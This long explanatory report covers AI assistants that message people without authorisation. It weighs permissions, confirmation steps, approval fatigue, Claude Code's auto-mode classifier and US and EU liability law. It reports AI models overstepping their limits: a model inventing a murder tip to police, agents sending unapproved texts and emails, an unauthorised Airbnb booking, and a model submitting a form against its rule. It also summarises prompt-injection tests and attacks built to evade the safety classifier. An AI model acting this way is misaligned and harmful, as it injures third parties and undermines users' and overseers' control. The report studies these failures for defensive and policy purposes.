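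Scores from different tests aren't comparable because each test defines harm differently. For this reason, *SEAM* (2026), a test of everyday hazards such as allergies and medicines that shouldn't be combined, does not compare its rate of harmful actions with those of other benchmarks. It instead compares how much agents improve within each test when someone states the danger openly, which is a sounder use of the figures.

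The tests may also understate some risks. Zhang and colleagues stopped each run after five minutes, but people leave agents running for days, which gives the agents more opportunities to write to someone. Most tests also count the messages sent without measuring their consequences, so a mistaken "Sounds good" to a colleague and a false accusation to an employer can each count as one unauthorised message.

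## Which constraints prevent unwanted actions, and what do they cost?

If a model wrongly tries to write to someone, a constraint can prevent harm by blocking the message. Constraints can apply at several points, from the permissions a user grants during setup to the logs a company reads afterwards. The table lists them in roughly that order, with cases that each would probably have stopped or missed.

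| Constraint | Would have stopped | Would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Texts from the OpenClaw agent whose owner thought he had disconnected it from WhatsApp | The South Korean text, if the user wanted to send other texts by voice |
| Separating instructions from text the assistant merely reads | Ash's bans, which came from a document an outsider had edited | The false murder tip, which no outsider caused |
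| Drafting without sending | Katie Jacobs Stanton's email | A draft with a mistake that the user overlooks |
| Confirmation that treats anything unclear as a no | The South Korean text, if Gemini misread a typed reply | The same text, if the user pressed "Yes" by accident |
| Limits on volume and new recipients | Most of Chris Boyd's 500 messages | One damaging message to a colleague |
| Special handling of emergency numbers and official forms | The false murder tip | The article attacking Scott Shambaugh |
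| A short delay with undo | A wrong message that the user notices at once | Anything sent while the user is asleep |
| Logs and prompt notice | Nothing, but the police might have waited less than 81 days to hear about the tip | Harm done before anyone reads the log |

### What an assistant can reach

Narrow permissions are the most dependable constraint, because an assistant without permission to send texts can't send one, no matter how badly it misjudges its user. But the permissions that phones and computers offer are often broad.

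Muse is an assistant that Meta launched in September 2026. A Meta employee reported that it had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that she hadn't knowingly connected to Muse. According to International Business Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests*, Reuters then tested Muse with help from Signal and the AI Now Institute. On an Android phone, Muse read Signal messages through its access to notifications. On a Mac, it used screenshots and the accessibility functions meant for disabled users. Similar requests failed on an iPhone.

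Meta replied that Muse could use other apps only through permissions that users had explicitly granted. That may well be true, but someone who grants access to notifications with parcel deliveries in mind may not realize that it also covers messages from their sister. GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site, considers the notification and accessibility permissions the most dangerous because each works across all apps at once.

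Reuters also reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions by Muse. Meta calls the actions isolated incidents. In one post, an employee said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without authorisation. A spending limit might have prevented that booking, but restricting Muse's access to messages wouldn't have.

In macOS 27.2, a single setting lets an app read and send email, edit contacts, record the screen and control other apps. International Business Times Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* reports that version 27.3 splits this setting into one for assistive technology and another for software that automates other apps. A user can then let an agent work with Mail but not Messages, or make it ask each time it needs access. An indicator in the menu bar shows when one app is controlling another.

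Apple released these changes to developers in a test version on 16 November 2026, and the public release should follow in December. They would keep an agent from texting when its user only wanted help with email. But users choose only between apps, so someone who lets an agent search Mail for a train ticket presumably lets it send email too. Existing permissions stay in force, so people who have already given an assistant broad access must find and narrow it themselves.

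Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) reports complaints from early testers that they can't dismiss the new indicator, which one user called "super annoying" for apps that already had permission. The German news report *macOS 27.3* adds that users can switch off the new warnings with typed commands, but they then lose some of the extra control. Apple will need to prevent agents with command-line access from doing the same.

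In November 2026, the messaging app Signal began blocking screenshots by default on iPhones with iOS 27 to keep Apple's Siri AI from reading messages off the screen. On Android, it turns on a similar block when it detects an assistant reading the screen, according to Help Net Security's *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* (2026). When the site's reporter tried to take a screenshot, the image showed only Signal's logo on a white background.

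The block protects the user's contacts as well as the user, which few settings do. But it has to be active on every device in the conversation, because an assistant can still read the messages on a device where it is switched off, according to Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents*. In The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages* (2026), Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, calls the protections "incomplete". They don't cover notifications or stored files, and Signal has no reliable way to block screenshots on a Mac. An assistant that can't see Signal's screen will probably find it harder to send messages there, but it may still be able to reply from notifications if it has access to them.

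Infosecurity Magazine's *Signal Moves to Block iOS and Android AI Agents From Reading Chats* reports that Signal wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give apps a documented way to opt out of access by assistants. This would be more reliable than watching for screen readers, and it would let people take ordinary screenshots again. iPhone users must now turn off Signal's block to take one, and can do so for only ten minutes, according to It's FOSS's *Signal Takes a Radical Step to Block Gemini and Siri*. But an opt-out would also let an app's developer overrule its users. A blind person who relies on an assistant to read and answer messages could lose that help unless the opt-out exempted assistive software.

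### What developers tell the model

Developers rely partly on written rules to keep an assistant from misusing the permissions it needs. Under the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, an assistant could suggest ways for a user to approach a peer they were having difficulties with, but should "in no circumstances" message the peer on its own.

For longer tasks, that edition required the assistant and user to share a "scope of autonomy", which sets out what the assistant may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. The scope also has an end time, after which the assistant must stop until the user confirms a new scope. For "sort out dinner with Sam", the scope might be to write to Sam and one restaurant, spend nothing and finish by six o'clock. If the restaurant is full, the assistant has to ask before trying another.

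OpenAI counted sending an email as a side effect. It told the assistant to prefer steps that are easy to reverse and disturb users and "non-users" as little as possible. The mention of non-users is welcome because such rules often leave them out, but it doesn't settle how much their convenience should count against the user's.

The same edition also separates instructions from text that the assistant only reads. Its ranking of instructions gives no authority by default to webpages, quoted text or the results of tool calls. In one example, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for a summary to email to colleagues. The article ends with a request to search the user's email for "SSN" (social security number) and forward any matches to a stranger. The assistant should write the summary and ask whether the user intended the request at the end.

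That request is easy to spot, but ordinary emails contain legitimate requests too. If a landlord writes "please reply to confirm Tuesday", an assistant that ignored such requests would not be much use for handling email. It has to treat the request as information about what the landlord wants, and get its user's permission before replying.

OpenAI has revised the document since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces a version organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares it with an earlier version and finds the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged. But the rule on controlling side effects has moved from the "root" level, which neither developers nor users can override, to a level where users can explicitly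 override it. The practical difference may be small, because users could already authorise particular side effects. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new edition also gives clearer guidance on authorisation.

A related rule, still at root level, requires the model to treat its side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even when the task looks like a test. Anthropic's model might have been slower to send the Philadelphia tip under such a rule. The advice in Anthropic's constitution to raise doubts before starting a task also suits messages, since an assistant that has second thoughts after inviting three of six guests leaves its user to sort out the partly sent invitations.

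OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect its updated guidelines, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026). In Wajo's test, GPT-5.6 Sol often contacted people without approval, about a year after OpenAI published its rule against messaging a peer without being asked.

### Drafts and confirmations

The safest messaging assistant would be unable to send messages. It would draft the text in the message box and leave the user to press send. If it misread a remark and drafted an unwanted message, the user could ignore the draft and would lose only a few seconds. This works well at a desk, but it is little use to a driver who wants to send a text without touching the phone.

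A confirmation step keeps more of the convenience, but it needs to show the recipient and the exact text. "Shall I tell Sam?" doesn't show which Sam will get the message or what he will read. The software should then send exactly the text it displayed, because the user hasn't approved any later changes by the model. It should send the message only after a clear yes to the confirmation question. If the user says nothing, insults the assistant or changes the subject, or if the microphone picks up a word from the television, the message should remain a draft.

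An assistant this strict will sometimes ask again after a real but vague yes, such as "fine, whatever". This is a minor inconvenience, since answering again takes seconds. But confirmation does little for the recipient when the user approves a bad message. Someone running a kindness agent might happily have approved the email to Rob Pike, and he would have been just as annoyed.

### When asking is worth the trouble

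As an invented example, suppose a user takes 5 seconds to check a message and 30 minutes (1,800 seconds) to put a wrong one right. If the user always notices an error when asked, each check takes 5 seconds and saves an average of 1,800 seconds multiplied by the chance that the message is wrong. Asking saves time overall if that chance exceeds 5 ÷ 1,800, or about 0.3% (one message in 360).

Users don't always notice, so the saving has to be multiplied by the share of errors they catch:

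minimum chance of error = 5 ÷ (1,800 × share of errors caught)

If users approve nine errors in ten, the threshold for asking rises to about 2.8%, or one message in 36. An assistant that gets one message in 100 wrong should ask an attentive user every time, but asking an inattentive user would take more time than it saved.

The result depends heavily on whose time is counted. The 30 minutes cover only the user's time, but the recipient may lose time too. If a false tip takes up 100 hours of detectives' time, asking the user saves time on average when the chance of error is above one in 72,000, or one in 7,200 if the user misses nine errors in ten. A user thinking only of their own time would want the assistant to ask far fewer questions than the police would.

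Five seconds may also be too low. If the user is in a meeting, the assistant has to wait for approval, and by then a message such as "I'm running late" is useless.

### Approval fatigue

Users probably catch a smaller share of errors when an assistant asks for approval too often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. OpenAI's 2025 rules also warned that repeated questions about trivial actions could get users into the habit of confirming everything.

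Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before running any command or changing any file, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites an earlier Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

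A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of them. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of Claude's plans, so they don't approve everything. But a user can reject a plan as a matter of taste, which is less likely with a command to list the files in a folder.

In an Anthropic experiment on attention, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, asked them to approve a clearly dangerous command in place of one of the usual requests. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because people who approve everything quickly also get through more requests.

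Using these rates with the same invented costs gives the following thresholds.

| Errors that the user catches | Asking pays if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.3% |
| 17% (early in a session) | 1.6% |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 2.0% |
| 5% (after 50 or more requests) | 5.6% |

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, though they knew someone was evaluating them. A text to a friend is also much easier to judge than a line of code. People may therefore be better at catching unwanted messages, at least embarrassing ones, but a polite message to the wrong Sam would be easier to miss.

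An assistant can prevent more errors by asking the user to approve fewer messages. Suppose it writes 1,000 messages, of which 990 are routine and have a 0.1% chance of being wrong, while ten are doubtful and have a 20% chance. Suppose also that each approval takes five seconds and each error takes 30 minutes to repair. Asking about every message takes 83 minutes, and if the user gets bored and catches only one error in ten, it saves about nine minutes of repairs. Asking about only the doubtful ten takes 50 seconds, and if the user is then attentive enough to catch nine errors in ten, it saves 54 minutes. But the assistant has to identify the doubtful messages, and it may assign high confidence to its worst mistakes.

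### Software that checks instead of the user

Anthropic has replaced most of Claude Code's requests for approval with an automatic check called auto mode. Before each tool call runs, software called a classifier checks it for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

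The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment, or 89%. Testers had approved 800 of those 937, and they stopped six commands that the classifier let through. Using both checks would have stopped 943, less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used each mode for different kinds of work.

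Two outside companies tested auto mode for Anthropic. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and no attempt succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models without auto mode, so this result is weak evidence of how much the classifier adds. Apollo Research designed attacks to get past the classifier. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

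All of these results come from programming, and Anthropic published them to justify a change to its own product. On 22 October 2026 it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Messages are harder to check this way. An email leaves the user's environment and usually can't be recalled, so a strict check would block every one. A useful check has to determine whether the user wanted this particular email, which the assistant may already have misjudged.

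### Limits that need little judgement

A cap on messages per hour is much simpler. If Boyd's agent sent its 500 messages within an hour and a half, a cap of five an hour would have let through ten at most. The software could also require approval before the assistant writes to anyone for the first time. That would have covered Rob Pike as well as the random contacts in Boyd's case. These limits should operate outside the model, because a model stuck in a loop may not track how much it has sent. They hinder a user who wants to invite 40 people to a party, but the user can raise the cap for that task.

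Emergency numbers need their own rule because failing to make a needed call can be as serious as making a false one. When a driver plainly asks for 911, the assistant should place the call at once and offer a chance to cancel. When it only infers that something is wrong, it should ask first, and act without an answer only if the user has arranged in advance what it should do in that case. In a typed conversation, "call 911" may be a character's line in a story, so a call button on the screen is safer than relying on the assistant to interpret the words.

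The obvious rule for official forms is that an agent may fill them in but a person must submit them. In one of Anthropic's tests, the company's model broke such a rule because it misjudged which click would submit the form. Browsers usually send a completed form in a type of message called a POST request, so the browser could hold these requests until a person approves them, whatever the button's label.

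But websites also use POST requests for logins and some searches, so asking users to approve every one would bring back approval fatigue. Requiring approval only for requests to government addresses would have missed the Philadelphia police site, whose address ends in ".com". A developer would need a list of police forces, courts, hospitals and complaints bodies, which would never be complete.

### Undo, logs and notice

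Gmail lets people cancel an email for a few seconds after pressing "send". An assistant could show what it is about to send, wait 20 seconds and go ahead unless the user objects. The user doesn't have to do anything when the message is correct, so a delay can be worthwhile even when errors are too rare to justify asking for approval each time.

With a delay, the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it, as with the old Emergency SOS countdown. That suits a routine text to a close friend while the user is looking at the screen, but it is a poor substitute for asking the user before sending an accusation to someone's employer.

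After a message has gone out, a good log helps people notice mistakes sooner, provided somebody reads it. The log should record what the assistant sent, what prompted the message and how the user approved it, in a place the assistant can't alter. A consumer assistant could show its user a short list each evening of everyone it had contacted, which would reveal odd messages that the recipients hadn't mentioned.

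Recipients also need to know when an assistant has sent a message. A label showing this, with a way to report mistakes, would let them check before taking offence. Some users will object because they don't want a colleague to know that software wrote their condolences. Detailed logs also create a privacy risk because they contain what other people wrote. A company could reduce this risk by deleting the text after a month and keeping only the time, the recipient and the type of action.

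### Is a cautious assistant still useful?

These constraints reduce the effort that an assistant saves. Arranging dinner for six might involve a dozen messages, and approving each one could take about as much effort as writing it. Checks can also make people less safe if they are annoying enough that people turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed its permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

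This is a good argument for asking less about actions that affect only the user and are easy to reverse. It is weaker when the action affects somebody else. A user who skips the checks on their own files takes most of the risk themselves, but Sam has no say in whether his friend has turned the checks off. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who makes roughly this distinction. He uses auto mode for all his own coding, but when Claude reviews a proposed change on his behalf, he checks the review before it goes out.

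A messaging assistant can't reduce friction as much this way, because most of what it does reaches other people and is hard to undo. But it can ask the user to approve the whole task at once. Before contacting anyone about the dinner, it could show the user the guest list, the wording of the invitation and the proposed dates. Claude Code's users rejected plans 13 times as often as individual requests, so people may well read a plan more carefully than the twelfth message they're asked to approve. The assistant could then send the invitations and handle ordinary replies without asking again, unless something came up that the plan didn't cover, such as a guest asking to bring someone else.

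## Who is responsible when an assistant harms a third party?

No constraint prevents every mistake, so assistants will sometimes harm people who never chose to use one. Those people can't sue the assistant, because software isn't a legal person and so can't own money or owe anyone a duty. They need a claim against a human or a company.

Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. In a 2024 case before a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline denied that it was liable for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, rejected the claim and ordered the airline to pay. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue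 that they took reasonable care.

Moffatt was a customer who had asked the company a question. Someone like Sam, who only receives a text from a friend's assistant, has no dealings with the company behind the assistant and needs another basis for a claim.

### What the user, the developer and the deploying company may owe

The older rules on automated software mostly concern contracts. Nearly all US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, and it allows such programs to make binding contracts even if no human knew about them at the time. If a user tells an assistant to book a table and accept the cancellation fee, the restaurant can usually hold the user to that agreement. The outcome is less clear when the assistant books something nobody wanted, as Meta's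 Muse reportedly did with a non-refundable Airbnb stay, because the booking has to be attributable to the user. These rules don't help someone who receives an insult or a false accusation.

That person would more likely rely on negligence. In general, they must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and acted carelessly, and that this caused harm for which the law allows compensation. The last condition rules out most claims over unwanted texts, because courts don't usually award damages for the confusion or disturbance a message causes. A job candidate who lost an offer because an AI agent shared their background check would have a much stronger case.

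A user could be careless in setting up or supervising an assistant. Someone who gives an assistant access to their notifications to track parcels has probably acted reasonably, even if it then answers a message from their sister. It is harder to defend a user who sees the assistant writing to strangers and leaves it running.

The developer may owe more, because it decides when the assistant asks for approval and what it can do by default. Google warns that screen automation might order something without permission, which would make it hard for the company to argue that nobody could have foreseen such an error. A warning on a help page may make a user more careful, but the third party never reads it. The third party also hasn't accepted the developer's terms of service, so a clause limiting the developer's liability to users wouldn't normally bind them.

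A company may also deploy an assistant that someone else developed, for example to email its customers. If an employee sends a harmful email in the course of their work, the employer is generally liable even if it did nothing wrong. An AI model isn't an employee, so to hold the company liable, a court would have to extend that rule or find that the company had been careless, perhaps by giving the agent its whole customer list without limiting the number of messages. Responsibility is easier to assign in the Philadelphia case, because Anthropic both developed the model and ran the test, and there was no user to share the blame.

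Some US courts describe carelessness with a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. A defendant is negligent if it failed to take a precaution whose burden was smaller than the expected loss:

burden of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

Suppose, with invented figures, that blocking its agents from submitting police forms would cost a developer $20,000 a year. Without the block, the agents send ten false tips a year, and each wastes $6,000 of detectives' time. The expected loss is $60,000 a year, so leaving out the block looks careless. But if the police's spam filter stops nine of the ten tips, the expected loss falls to $6,000 and the block no longer seems worth its cost. This comparison would then reward the developer for a filter the police paid for. Courts rarely do this calculation with real numbers, and they have good reason not to apply it mechanically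 here.

A false statement about a named person may also be defamation. In 2025 a court in Georgia ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host who sued OpenAI after ChatGPT gave a journalist the false information that he had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and hadn't believed the claim. OpenAI's defence would be weaker if the same claim had reached Walters's employer as a text from a colleague, because the text would have carried no warning.

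In the European Union, a new directive on product liability treats software as a product, and member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person won't have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not embarrassment, so it could help someone hurt in a police raid that an assistant had set off.

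All these claims are hard to prove without the assistant's records. Someone who receives an odd text may not know that software wrote it, and few people would sue to find out.

### False reports to the police

Several Pennsylvania offences might seem to cover the false murder tip. The table's wording comes from the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Perjury and Falsification in Official Matters*, part of the state's criminal code.

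| Offence | What a prosecutor must prove | Difficulty with the Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely incriminating another | A person knowingly gave police false information, intending to implicate someone | The tip didn't identify anyone |
| Reporting a fictitious incident | A person reported an incident knowing that it did not occur | The murder was real |
| Pretending to have information | A person pretended to give information, knowing they had none | The model did this, but it isn't a person |
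| False alarm | A person knowingly caused a false alarm of a fire or other emergency | An unsolved murder isn't a current emergency |
| Unsworn falsification | A person made a written statement they didn't believe, intending to mislead a public servant | Nobody at Anthropic is known to have intended this |

The third offence comes closest to applying. The tip claimed to offer information about a homicide, but its sender had none. If a human had sent the same tip, a prosecutor would have had a straightforward case for a third-degree misdemeanour. But Anthropic says that it didn't know about the tip until long after the model had sent it. Even if "person" can include a company, someone whose knowledge counts as the company's would have had to know what the model was doing.

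Anthropic's staff knew that the model was inventing tasks on random webpages. Letting it do so may well have been careless, but criminal law distinguishes between taking a risk and knowing that something will happen. The distinction would matter less if a tester had told the model to make up a murder tip, because the tester would have known the tip was false and used software to send it. A company that learned of one false tip and kept running the same test would also find it harder to claim ignorance.

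Removing the requirement of knowledge would close the gap, but it would also expose witnesses to prosecution for honest mistakes, which are common. A neighbour who calls the police shouldn't face that risk for misremembering the colour of a car. A narrower offence, aimed at companies that let automated systems write to the police without reasonable safeguards, would be better because it wouldn't affect human witnesses.

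Requiring knowledge also makes it difficult to punish anyone for an accidental 911 call. In the Reddit user's account of Gemini, the user had refused to call, so they didn't knowingly cause a false alarm. Google wouldn't have done so either unless it knew that Gemini was going to call.

The police could instead sue to recover their costs. But many US courts don't let public authorities bill a careless person for emergency services, which taxpayers have already funded, unless a statute allows it. So a city might not recover its costs even if it proved that a developer had been negligent.

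### How US officials responded

The day after Anthropic met the Philadelphia police, Joe Gabriel Simonson, a spokesman for the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told reporters that the company's disclosure concerned incidents involving "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems", according to the United Arab Emirates news agency WAM (2026). "Fraudulent" usually implies an intention to deceive, which would be hard to prove about the tip.

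The phrase came from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published its full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The statement calls on Anthropic to provide "remediation services" to the affected organisations and "any harmed Americans". A State Department official gave the same reporters firmer figures of one visa application in May and 19 in August.

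The task force described the new duty on AI companies to report incidents as "not optional" but named no penalty for those that ignore it. Its statement refers to a memorandum of understanding with the companies, and promises in such a document aren't necessarily enforceable. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting a week later, on 15 October. The task force did commission a report on AI risks that will cover "model control and accountability", and one of its leaders will build a system for companies to report breaches and other problems to the government. The meeting started a 120-day period for settling the government's approach, which ends in mid-February 2027.

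The FTC has stronger tools. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the agency had announced no formal action against either company by 4 November. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could be expensive and force it to change the design of its models.

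US law lets the FTC act against deceptive or unfair business practices. Deception concerns what a company tells people, such as a promise that its assistant acts only on command. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Sam's case meets the avoidance part of this test, because he has no way to avoid his friend's assistant. The test is harder to apply to the Philadelphia tip, since a police department isn't an ordinary consumer and the spam filter prevented any serious injury. But many small harms can add up to a substantial one, so the FTC might have a better case against a company whose assistant sent unwanted texts to thousands of people.

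Ferguson said in September that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots do. According to Infobae, he also said that logs showed the systems were following instructions and not acting on their own. If he is right, it is easier to hold the companies responsible. But the Philadelphia model followed an instruction to invent tasks and also invented a witness without being told to.

ABC News reports that a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". The group wasn't the target of the attack, so the case may depend partly on whether it has the right to sue.

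### Unsolicited calls and messages

An unwanted phone call can break the law even if nobody meant harm. The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an artificial or recorded voice. On 8 February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that the restriction covers AI-generated voices, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *TCPA unsolicited robocall ban now includes AI generated voices* (2024). The caller needs the recipient's prior express consent unless the call has an emergency purpose or another exemption applies. The message must identify whoever is responsible for the call, as JD Supra's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Fall Under TCPA Restrictions* explains.

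The law works better for some assistants than for others:

| What the assistant does | Does the rule on artificial voices apply? |
|---|---|
| Dials Sam so that the user can talk to him | No, because Sam hears a human voice |
| Speaks to Sam on his mobile phone | Probably, and Sam must have consented |
| Speaks to a 911 operator | Yes, unless the call is for emergency purposes |
| Sends Sam a text | No, because a text has no voice |

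Texts can fall under a separate rule on automatic dialling systems, but in 2021 the US Supreme Court limited that rule to equipment that generates numbers randomly or in sequence. An assistant that picks a recipient from a contact list does neither, so this law gives the least protection against the most common kind of unwanted message.

When the law does apply, Sam can sue for $500 per call, or up to three times that if the violation was deliberate, but he must show who made the call. The FCC considered a similar problem in 2015, when some apps were texting invitations to their users' contacts. It treated the user as the sender if the user chose the recipients and pressed a button to send the invitations. If the app wrote to everyone in the contact list by itself, the app's company was the sender. By that reasoning, a user who approves a call would be the caller, while a developer whose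 assistant calls someone unprompted would be responsible for it. This division is sensible, but courts may not adopt it, because the Supreme Court held in 2025 that trial courts don't have to accept the FCC's reading of the statute.

The FCC has also proposed that AI callers disclose during the call that they are using AI. The privacy group EPIC supports this and wants callers to get specific consent for AI calls in which the software holds a conversation. EPIC accepts that the risk varies, since many AI calls only remind someone of a medical appointment. A bill in Congress, H.R. 1027, would require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to imitate a human, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts*.

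Another rule, on withdrawing consent, would make a request to stop apply to all future robocalls and automated texts from the same caller, even on unrelated subjects. The FCC has delayed this rule until 31 January 2027, according to Orrick's *FCC extends robocall consent revocation rule waiver to January 2027* (2026). In September 2026 the FCC also put forward a draft order to modernise its consent rules, described in its *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026). These rules suit a bank that calls thousands of customers better than they suit Sam, who may want to stop his friend's assistant from calling while still hearing from his friend.

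Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this duty. In 2026 the EU adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The original proposal for these amendments left the starting date of the disclosure duty unchanged.

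An assistant that phones a restaurant and negotiates a booking clearly interacts with the person who answers. A single text that a user has read and approved is more like a letter written with a spelling checker. An assistant that answers Sam's messages all afternoon in the user's name falls between these cases. Sam is having a conversation with software, so Article 50 should arguably apply, but a developer might reply that it intended the assistant to interact with the user, not Sam. The article would protect third parties better if it covered anyone the assistant writes to without a human approving the words.

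### Reading and answering other people's messages

An assistant can affect someone's privacy without sending them anything. A Mac user can install ChatGPT's Messages plugin without approval from the people who wrote the messages. The user has to approve three permissions, including Full Disk Access, which lets software read nearly all the files on the computer. The security expert Paul Walsh told Sataua that his contacts "will never be notified" if he installs the plugin, and compared it to spyware.

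Dave Richardson of the mobile security company Lookout thinks "spyware" is a little too strong, because the feature is off by default and spyware usually works without the user's permission. He is right about the user, but the difference is smaller for the people they correspond with, who don't know about the access in either case. Richardson also sees a significant risk in opening a private channel to other companies.

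People have always been able to show a friend's message to somebody else. Walsh regards a screenshot as a breach of trust by one person, whereas the plugin brings another company into the conversation. The Jerusalem Post's opinion article *When your AI reads someone else's messages too* adds that a screenshot reveals one message that someone chose to share, while an assistant can search the whole written history of a relationship whenever its user asks a question. This argument about scale is better, because a person who shares one message has read it and can leave out any mention of a friend's illness.

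OpenAI says that the plugin doesn't build an index of messages, but if the user chooses to keep a ChatGPT conversation in the cloud, any messages in it are stored there too. They may stay until the user deletes them, and ChatGPT can use them in its memories of the user. Walsh warns that the authorities might then ask for a copy that Apple couldn't have given them because of end-to-end encryption. The user's correspondents can't opt out of this storage or find out whether such a copy exists.

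The law gives third parties limited help. US federal wiretap law generally allows interception if one participant agrees, and some states, including California, require everyone's consent for confidential conversations. But these laws mainly protect communications in transit, and the plugin reads messages that have already arrived. EU data protection law exempts purely personal activities, so a user searching old messages for a restaurant's name probably has no legal duty to the friend who suggested it. The exemption doesn't cover a company that processes the messages on the user's behalf. Lawyers and doctors also have confidentiality duties that they can't waive by their own consent.

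The correspondent has more at stake once the assistant starts answering, because someone who believes they are writing to a friend may reveal things they would never tell a company's software. A short notice at the start of an automated reply would let them decide what to write next, but it wouldn't protect the years of messages they sent before the plugin existed.

### Who should bear the cost?

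One proposal is to make developers liable for the harm their assistants do, even if no one can prove carelessness. Developers choose the defaults, hold many of the records and can spread the cost across millions of customers. The European Commission proposed a milder version in 2022, which would have helped injured people obtain evidence and let courts presume a link between a company's fault and the harm. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

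The main objection to strict liability is that developers would protect themselves by removing useful functions. A company that had to pay for every mistaken 911 call might stop its assistant from calling 911 at all, which would leave an injured driver worse off. Strict liability could also ruin someone like OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who doesn't control how people run his software. A reasonable compromise would be to apply strict liability to companies that operate finished assistants for the public, and to hold volunteers liable only if they failed to take reasonable care.

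Others would hold users responsible for whatever they permit an assistant to do, since users benefit from the assistant and are often the only people who can switch it off. This is fair when someone makes an informed choice, such as turning off confirmation for a particular conversation, knowing that messages will go out unread. It works badly for broad permissions, because a person who grants access to notifications hasn't meaningfully agreed to every reply the assistant might send. Many users also couldn't pay for serious harm, so the injured person would recover nothing.

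A third proposal would require companies to notify the people affected, which would cost much less than compensating them. The government would learn of incidents through the White House's planned reporting system, but the person who received the message might not be told.

For consumer assistants, the strongest objection to mandatory notice is privacy. A company can't tell a recipient that a text was a mistake unless it knows the user didn't want to send it, and finding out could mean reading private conversations. A notice might also reveal something the user would rather keep from the recipient. Both problems are smaller if the user starts the process by reporting the unwanted message. The assistant could then offer to send the recipient a correction saying that software sent the original by mistake, and the company could keep a record that the recipient could request in a dispute.
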